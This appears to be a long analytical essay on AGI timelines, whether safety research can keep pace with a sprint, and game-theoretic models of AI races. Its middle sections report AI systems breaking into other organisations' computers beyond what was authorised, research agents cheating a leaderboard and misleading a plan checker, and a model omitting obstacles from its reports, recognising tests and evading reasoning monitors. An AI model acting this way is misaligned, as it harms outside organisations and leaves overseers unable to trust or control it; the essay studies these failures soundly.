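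Another test has the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. An earlier forecast by the same team, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would be about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra, released in September 2026, probably manages 15 to 40 minutes. The exact figure is uncertain because Astra can already do nearly all of the tasks.

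### Why progress might slow around 2030

If feedback cannot sustain itself, fast progress depends on fast growth in compute and staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The computing power a dollar buys grows roughly 1.35-fold a year, so spending has to grow about 2.4-fold a year to sustain that rate. If spending starts at $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2029 and nearly $15 trillion in 2030, almost half of today's US GDP, and would exceed today's US GDP in 2031.

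A rough calculation shows how much progress might then slow. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year and algorithms have improved about threefold, so together they have multiplied the effective compute behind the largest models by about 13.5 each year. If spending instead grows by only 5% a year, better chips would still let training compute grow about 1.4-fold. If research effort grows as fast as compute and the return to research is 1, algorithms would also improve about 1.4-fold a year. Effective compute would then roughly double each year, and progress, measured in doublings, would fall to about a quarter of its former pace.

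A runway could make a sensible forecast shift by more than a decade after a few disappointing years. For example, someone might think that, if AGI has not yet arrived, it has a 15% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030 and a 4% chance in each year after that. At the start of 2027, this person's median date would be about the end of 2031. If 2030 ended without AGI, the median would jump to 2047.

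The argument does not set a fixed deadline, because AI that earned enough money, or raised economic output enough, could pay for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still fund much of their spending. Davidson has modelled these wider feedback loops with other economists. Chan and colleagues report his finding that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. But factories and power stations take years to build, so these loops would run much more slowly than one that needed only better software.

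Shortages of training data could also slow progress before 2030. Chan and colleagues say that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028, though AI can generate its own training material in mathematics and coding.

A national project started now might bring transformative AI forward by about two years. A sprint that began after the slowdown would probably gain less time, even if researchers had produced a roadmap by then.

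### Have forecasts converged?

On a runway, well-informed people should increasingly agree on when AGI will arrive, and each year of work should bring it about a year closer. Neither has happened. In April 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected an automated coder, meaning AI that can do all of an AI project's programming, in mid-2028. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in June, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, if it arrives before 2100. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends gave central estimates for AGI in the 2030s.

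Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from definitions. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. An automated coder could be very bad at most of these jobs. Sarma and colleagues use a 2023 survey of AI researchers to show that definitions can produce gaps of this size. The median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but did not expect full automation of labour until 2116. Rewording a question could also shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stayed the same.

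The condition matters too, but it makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. The institute's experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Someone who gave that 80% chance and had a conditional median of 2050 would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%.

Different definitions of AGI can't explain all the disagreement about timelines. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Forecasts that avoid the word AGI also differ widely. In August 2025, a group of experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, while a group of experienced forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without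 human help. Clark was forecasting a different event and had seen nine more months of progress, but all three forecasts concern how far AI will speed up AI research.

Forecast dates also move more than they would during a runway. In the surveys that Sarma and colleagues describe, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. If researchers had been working through a known list of problems, one year of work should not have changed the date by more than a decade. The survey answers are old, but the team that tested Astra also saw its forecast for 2028 overtaken within months.

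A person could expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050, but would have to explain the 22-year gap. Software progress might slow because r is below 1, or because experiments need more chips than anyone can supply. AI might also become very good at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, without learning the less clearly defined work that most professionals do. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Someone who expects none of these obstacles should expect AGI within a few years of the automated coder, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how strong and how broad the feedback loop is.

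## Would safety research be easier or harder on a runway?

On a runway, safety researchers would know roughly what kind of system they had to make safe, so they could target their work better. But a sprint would leave them fewer years to do it. The net effect depends on whether money and staff can speed up safety research as much as the rest of the project.

The main technical problem in safety research is alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. A project's roadmap might cover every step to a system that can do all cognitive work without showing how to make that system safe. AI research could then be on a runway to AGI while alignment research still lacked its basic ideas.

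### The case for working late

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should work on dangers that could destroy humanity's future. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later find that the danger lay elsewhere, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that new tools have made the work easy. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Surveys at the time gave even odds of human-level AI by around 2040 or 2050, so he was considering a gap of 25 to 35 years.

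He recommended spending the early years on things that would be useful whatever the final danger looked like, such as choosing a direction, training people and recruiting others. He suggested that an hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was real or give the subject enough academic standing to attract more researchers.

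On a runway, researchers could largely foresee what the final system would be like, so they could test smaller or earlier relatives of it and expect many of the results to carry over. Holden Karnofsky proposed "nearcasting" in 2022 as a way to get some of this benefit sooner. He asks what developers should do, assuming that transformative AI arrives soon in a world much like the present one. A plan made this way can deal with real companies and training methods. It may be useless if the assumption is wrong, but on a runway the assumption would be close to true.

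*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff*, an online essay that tries to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning, applies a similar argument to society as a whole. Once highly capable AI exists, researchers can experiment on it, legislators can respond to something they can see, and the public can adapt. A developer might therefore sensibly hurry now to gain more time at the end. The essay's two writers do not fully accept this argument, and they admit that they lack the technical knowledge to judge how hard alignment is, which they consider one of the main points of disagreement.

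One reader of the essay guessed that pausing for six months now would mean losing only about three months later, so a pause would do more harm than good if a late month were worth more than two early ones. Another guessed that a late month was worth ten early ones. A third objected that a company can decide to hurry but cannot choose a slow takeoff, because the speed of a takeoff depends mostly on the technology. If so, a company that hurries gives up early time and may get nothing in return.

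The argument that time for safety research is most valuable in the last stretch before transformative AI counts against a sprint, although it is usually made in favour of moving fast. A sprint shortens that stretch. If it cut the stretch from ten years to three, safety researchers would lose seven of what the argument says are their most valuable years. Someone who accepts the argument should want to reach the runway early and then move along it slowly, but a sponsor who is afraid of a rival will want the opposite.

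### Five years of work in a three-year sprint

Ord also gave serial depth as a reason for starting early, meaning that deep safety research may consist largely of steps that have to happen in order. He was less certain of this than of anything else in the essay, partly because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is ten years away at the ordinary pace and that a sprint would take three. One safety problem needs five years of sequential work, because researchers have to build a system, watch how it fails, work out why, and design the next test around the answer. Extra staff would not shorten any of these steps.

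| When the safety work starts | Ten-year path | Three-year sprint |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the path begins | Seven years to spare | Finished just as AGI arrives |
| On the first day | Five years to spare | Two years short |
| 40% of the way along, when the design is settled | One year to spare | 3.2 years short |

If researchers wait for the design, they can still finish the work in time on the ten-year path, but most of it will be undone when AGI arrives on the sprint. So the advice to work late is good only if the late period is long enough, and a sprint could begin with little warning. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord says that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, so people should plan a portfolio of work that suits that uncertainty. A reasonable portfolio would include starting now on the problems that look most sequential, even though some of the effort will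 be wasted.

The sponsor could also sprint for three years and then wait for two. AGI would arrive after five years, half the time it would take at the ordinary pace, and the safety work would be complete. But the sponsor would have to leave an almost finished system unused for two years after paying an enormous amount to get it quickly.

Nobody knows whether alignment requires five years of sequential work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. The forecaster Eli Lifland agrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that choices matter, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not believe that researchers, even with help from AI, are only a year or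 two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. If he is right, the five years in the example may be too few.

A settled design could also turn out to be the wrong one. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the danger comes from training AI systems to act and pursue goals. Developers may specify a goal badly, so that a system meets it as written but not as intended. Even with a well-specified goal, a system can learn a different one that produces the same behaviour in training, and the difference may appear only after release. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could help with research and check what other AI systems were about to do. So far it is a research plan, and nobody has shown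 that it could compete with the agents that companies are building.

If the warnings about AI agents are right, a runway to AGI based on agents would make it easier to study the wrong kind of system. By the time researchers were sure the design was flawed, the project would have bought its chips, hired its staff and written its software around it. The Manhattan Project recovered from a similar problem when it abandoned the plutonium gun in 1944. But its physicists had measured the impurity that made the gun unworkable, so nobody could seriously argue for keeping it. A fault in an AI system's goals could be much easier to dispute, especially if the system passed its tests.

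### Can AI speed up safety research as much?

If AI systems could do safety research, five years of sequential work might fit into three. The work would have to go about 1.7 times faster. But if half of the five years consisted of training runs and trials that nobody could shorten, the other half would have to go five times faster. If the runs and trials took more than three years, speeding up the other work would not be enough.

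AI would also speed up the rest of the project. If it made everything twice as fast, AGI would arrive after a year and a half, and the safety work would take two and a half years. The gap would shrink from two years to one, but the safety work would still be only 60% complete when AGI arrived. For the safety work to finish in time, AI would have to speed it up about 1.7 times as much as research on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do.

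In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* asked whether language models could help alignment researchers as much as they were already helping to build their own successors. It introduced a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The study described human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment because there were far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

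Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried the idea on ten faults, including deception, inventing facts, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and complying with disguised harmful requests. They chose faults that other researchers had already learned to measure. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

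- The agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked.
- A second AI system checked the code for shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying the answers of a stronger model.
- The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
- A separate program tested the model and put the result on a shared leaderboard.

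A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. Raising a model from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

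For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. That supports testing on models similar to the final system, although a sprint might jump to a model hundreds of times larger than its predecessors.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage, because they could pick the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the people could not test and improve their ideas. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Excluding the training chips, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

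In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised that version's score on a simulated safety audit to 65%. This was fairly close to the 72% scored by the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, at least on the ten faults that the audit covered.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but some had tried to mislead the system that checked their plans. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. The team acknowledges that more determined cheating might be harder to catch.

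The agents made good use of extra compute but did not explore very widely. When they worked on the problem of models giving in to users, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach.

The team first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is a fair description because each of the ten faults had a test that a program could score within minutes. Anthropic says nobody checked whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, as they would have to in a real model.

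Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute had already explained, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), why success of this kind might not extend to the most important decision, whether to use a powerful new system. Before a developer uses one, somebody has to estimate how likely it is to be secretly working against its developers. Testing this directly would mean giving the system a chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, which people may be consistently bad at judging. AI trained to satisfy human reviewers would also tend to produce errors that reviewers miss. The safety assessment could therefore be convincing but wrong, even if the AI doing the research was not trying to deceive anyone.

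Much of their concern is about studies that share a hidden weakness. Suppose five studies each find a system safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. But if half of each study's risk comes from one assumption that they all share, the chance is about 10%, roughly 300 times higher. Copies of the same model are likely to share assumptions. Human researchers share them too, so the argument shows that automated research needs more careful checking, but it doesn't show that people would do the research safely.

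Bowkis and colleagues also explain why AI may help capability research more than alignment research. A developer working on capability can train a model, score it and try again, and a mistake wastes some time and money. In alignment, a mistake may go unnoticed until a dangerous system is already in use. Chen and colleagues accept much of this, and warn that harder faults may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so researchers would need many long trials to observe them and alignment could improve more slowly than capability. AI can probably speed up safety work a great deal for faults that researchers can already measure, but there is no good evidence yet that it can do the same for the rest.

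### Stopping late: the evidence from 2026

Four leading companies disclosed in 2026 that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. In July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, about a week after the company detected an intruder. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta and Google reported similar events during security tests. In general, systems good at pursuing a task went beyond what their developers had authorised, and the barriers around them were weaker than the developers believed.

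The companies did not always find or disclose these problems quickly. Google disclosed its May incidents in September, after a newspaper had asked about them. A four-month delay would keep other researchers from learning from the mistake for about a ninth of a three-year sprint.

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work at least twice.

| Company | What it stopped or held back | For how long | Stated reason |
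|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Some training | Part of the summer | Claude had taken unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Under two weeks, until 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September; GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days later | The model did not meet OpenAI's safety standard |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment |

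*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety rules. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that, in deciding what to do about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had to balance the model's increased persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful for AI that does long research projects, so developers would often face the same trade-off in a sprint.

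These decisions count against the view that a company in a race will never stop. Anthropic's last delay is the most encouraging because the company says no incident prompted it. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But six weeks is only about 6% of the two years missing from the example above.

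The companies used the time mainly for security. OpenAI blocked internet access during training and had teams of AI agents attack its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). This work can be split into many tasks done in parallel, so companies can get a lot of it done even in a short pause.

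Alignment does not seem to have improved as quickly. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model it had held back. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. Thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes unchanged scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, though the scores alone are not enough to tell whether he is right.

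OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in December. Its fixed tests cover only known risks, and models can recognise the tests and adjust their answers, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026). The company now also monitors real use and runs AI agents that search for bad behaviour. Automated researchers like those Chen and colleagues built would have the same difficulty, because they can improve only what the tests measure.

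Holding back a release also does less for safety on a runway than it may seem, because a company can keep using the unreleased model for its own research. During a sprint, the most capable system would probably be one the public had never seen. In November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. The companies had discussed keeping future models inside the laboratory or halting the training of more advanced ones, but had announced no general halt. Anthropic said that keeping a model in-house does not remove the risks.

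Anthropic's newest rule deals with internal use more directly. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable, but alignment and security researchers can use it immediately. This is a small attempt to give safety work the larger share of AI help that it needs, according to the earlier calculation. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

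Suppose a three-year sprint produces three such models a year and all capability research stops during each wait. Nine waits of 14 days would add about four months, nine of 60 days about a year and a half, and nine of 90 days about two years and three months. Only the 90-day waits would leave enough time to solve the five-year safety problem. In practice the waits would add less time, because researchers could continue working with the previous model.

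Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, as a business risk in its stock-market listing documents, so the writer believes that it did postpone something, but notes that it kept releasing products. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had some access to OpenAI's systems and found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

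The longest delay the newsletter mentions is about four months, from February to June, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model. A sponsor who sprinted for three years and then waited for the safety work would have to hold back AGI for six times as long.

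## Would states and companies race or cooperate?

A government that raced to AGI and then held it back for two years would need to be confident that no rival was about to build it too. Levin and Maas thought governments would find it very hard to stay confident of this during a runway period.

Levin and Maas argued that in 2020 governments had fairly good reasons to cooperate on AI. Cooperation brought good publicity and less competition, and a government that broke an agreement would gain little in the short run beyond things like better cyberweapons. AGI would be worth far more, but it was distant and uncertain. Levin and Maas feared that these conditions might give people working on AI governance a false sense of security. In their view, an agreement may last only while each government concludes that it could not sprint to AGI at any price. Once scientists have a roadmap, a sprint becomes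 possible and the temptation to break the agreement becomes much greater. Each government would also realise that its rival could sprint, so it might start immediately, before it was sure that the runway existed. This could happen even if neither government wanted AGI for conquest.

Levin and Maas expected a sudden change if the runway depended on a few theoretical breakthroughs. If progress comes mainly from steadily growing inputs, as much of it has since 2020, governments should change their estimates of a sprint's chance of success more gradually. But a gradual change in an estimate can still lead to a sudden change in a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI would be worth 100 to a government, and that the government would lose 10 in money and trust by sprinting. The sprint is worth starting only if its chance of success is above 10%. A government whose estimate rose from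 4% to 9% over several years would keep its agreements throughout, but might abandon them after one more encouraging result.

Private spending has grown since 2020, so a state can no longer outspend the leading companies as easily. This weakens the argument somewhat, because a government would gain less from a sprint than Levin and Maas assumed, unless it thought that even a short lead would be decisive.

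### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

Levin and Maas described the choice on a runway as a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate the view they oppose with simple payoffs. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

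Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change two of these numbers. They reduce the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, because a race would leave less time for safety research and for slow political work such as passing laws and negotiating treaties. They reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only for strict dominance, because racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A government with any doubt about its rival would therefore still race. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, but that order alone produces this result. Their case therefore depends on two further claims: that one country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, and that treaties or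 threats can change the payoffs.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that even the winner of a race to build superintelligence, rather than AGI, would probably regret racing. For the sake of argument, they accept race supporters' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

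- A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack the project before it finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. Secrecy would be difficult, because the rival could watch energy use, construction and supply chains.
- A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its owner if it escaped control. It would have to improve extremely fast to leave every rival behind, so its developers would have little time to work out how to control it.
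- Even if the system obeyed orders, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over their own country. A race to protect democracy could therefore end it.

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers not to race if it expects the same of the other. In their example, each country gets 10 points if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

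The amount of trust needed depends on the payoffs. Let N be a country's payoff if neither races, U its payoff for racing alone, R its payoff if both race, and L its payoff if only its rival races. Restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is greater than

(R − L) / [(N − U) + (R − L)]

| Payoffs | N | U | R | L | How sure a country must be of its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
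| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount of confidence is enough |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Even certainty produces only a tie |
| The same, with a less attractive solo race | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 50% |
| Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 11% |

Most of the disagreement is therefore about U, what a country would gain by racing alone. The numbers are only illustrative, so we can't tell from them which game governments are really playing. Governments act on their beliefs, so one that underestimates the dangers of winning will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma.

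Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might knowingly take a terrible risk. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. But if an agreement could reduce the 20% to 5%, the same government would hold back, so it matters greatly whether each side can check what the other is doing.

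They are optimistic about such checks because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. The leading companies now use the same chips for research and to serve customers, which suggests otherwise. Inspectors could count a company's chips fairly easily, but telling what the chips were being used for would be much harder.

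The "one-off" part of Levin and Maas's description is also doubtful. It fits a race in which the loser never gets another move. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest a country may need to be many steps ahead to dominate a rival. They also think rivals could stay close by stealing models. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, while resisting a determined state takes level four or five. A country that fell behind could also sabotage the leader's project. An intelligence explosion might produce a larger lead, but it would make the leader more likely to lose control of its system.

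A 3.5-year sprint would give rivals time to notice and respond, so neither side would have to treat the decision to race as final. A one-off game better describes a secret sprint, or the last few months of an open one.

### How a close race could make AGI less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure on rival teams to neglect safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

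A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity, from 0 if a team does not mind who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader's safety follows in three steps:

1. The second team would get s₂ if it won and (1 − e)s₁ if it lost. It keeps cutting safety to win until the two are equal, so s₂ = (1 − e)s₁.
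2. The leader needs only to stay just ahead of the second team's score, so it can afford to be safer by the size of its lead. This means s₁ = s₂ + Δ.
3. Putting the first result into the second gives s₁ = (1 − e)s₁ + Δ, and therefore s₁ = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

If e is 0.8, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. An advantage of 0.6 raises the safety level to 0.75 and lowers the chance of disaster to 25%. The leader takes no precautions if it has no advantage, and every precaution if its advantage is 0.8 or more.

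Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be safer when they know less. The next table applies their formulas to races with an enmity of 0.8. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
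|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, maximum capability 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| Two teams, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| Five teams, maximum capability 2 | 50% | 60% | 60% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so do two teams that know they are close. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the ignorance in the first column, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. With a roadmap, organisations would know how hard AI would be, and that ignorance would end.

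Levin and Maas want researchers to publish measures of how close the runway is. They considered whether such measures could be dangerous, but thought it better for everyone to ask openly than for governments to search for answers in private. The model's result suggests that they should have given the danger more weight.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dispute the 2013 model's assumption that a team with even a tiny advantage always wins. Real research involves luck, so they added a measure of decisiveness, meaning how reliably the better-performing team wins. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that races are safer when teams know each other's capability than when each knows only its own, except at high decisiveness. Teams that discover they are far apart in capability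 compete less, while teams that discover they are close may drastically reduce safety.

Economists have a standard formula for such contests, in which a team whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness. The table shows the results when this formula replaces certain victory for the higher-scoring team in the earlier two-team race, with an enmity of 0.8 and both teams' capabilities known.

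| Decisiveness | Chance that a score 0.1 higher wins | Disaster if teams are equal | Disaster with a lead of 0.2 | Disaster with a lead of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2.5 | 56% | 0% | 4% | 7% |
| m = 5 | 62% | 50% | 47% | 27% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 75% | 25% |

When luck matters a lot, a team gains little by cutting safety, so even equal teams are careful. A large lead is then slightly harmful, because the team behind takes more risks and may still win. As luck matters less, a race between equal teams becomes very dangerous, and a large lead makes it safer.

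A runway would probably make the race more decisive, because extra resources would produce progress more reliably. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively conclude that openness about capabilities is beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages. On a runway, openness could do harm if the two leading countries were nearly level, though it would still help if one were far ahead and both knew it. Levin and Maas's proposal therefore looks reasonable before a runway but riskier once one has begun.

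Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider cases where the loser's safety matters. In a real race, the country that came second might have an AI almost as powerful as the winner's, and just as able to cause a disaster. They found that the more the loser affects the overall risk, the more dangerous the race becomes. Each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, much as each country bears only part of the harm from its own carbon emissions.

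The percentages are unreliable as forecasts because the models reduce safety to a single number, assume that every precaution slows a team down, and let each team choose only once. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. They warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

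### What players did in simulated races

Games let people bluff, bargain and misunderstand each other, none of which the equations include. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, split into four teams. Two teams played governments, normally the United States and China, and two played technology companies.

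Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI technologies to research, and it can keep either choice secret. A facilitator works out the consequences. When a team reaches the most advanced level of AI, a dice roll helps determine whether that AI is safe.

Several patterns kept recurring:

- More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, so there was no single winner.
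- The side that was losing often attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Players usually formed national blocs, with each government supporting its own country's companies.
- Companies emphasised safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it in their own research.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with large research resources cheated.

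The attacks support Katzke and Futerman's warning about war, and the cheating supports Levin and Maas's doubts about agreements. But good endings almost always required cooperation. The facilitators concluded that the best chance of one came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years, and signing a treaty with strict checks. They also came to think each side needed a guarantee that it could keep its own system of government, whoever built the AI first.

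The games are weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. One purpose of the game was to teach people about catastrophic risks from AI, and many players already worked in the field or were training to join it. Some results came partly from the rules, which made companies outpace governments unless governments acted early. Katzke and Futerman cite the same games as evidence that a losing state might attack, so the two papers are not fully independent on this point.

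### Who would run a national or international project?

A government that decided to pool AI resources could run the project alone, share it with allies or invite its rivals to join. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) ranks three arrangements from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven qualities.

| Quality | Private companies | One government | US-led alliance |
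|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A single government can vet staff and guard buildings more strictly than a company can. But other countries would fear the government might use the AI against them, and its own leaders might use the AI to weaken democracy. Belfield also doubts that the US government could easily take over the leading companies. Buying them at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would provoke strong legal and political opposition.

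Belfield prefers a partnership between companies and a US-led alliance of countries. Allies could share the cost, and they control resources the project would need. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies dominate important parts of chip production, Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, and France, Canada and Scandinavia have plentiful electricity. Involving several governments would also make it harder for one leader to misuse the results. The disadvantages include having to share decisions and giving spies more opportunities. His model is the F-35 fighter jet programme, which he admits is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

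His rankings are judgements, and he says he wants to contribute to the debate, not settle it. The alliance ranks first on five of the seven qualities but last on feasibility, which matters a lot if a sprint has to begin quickly.

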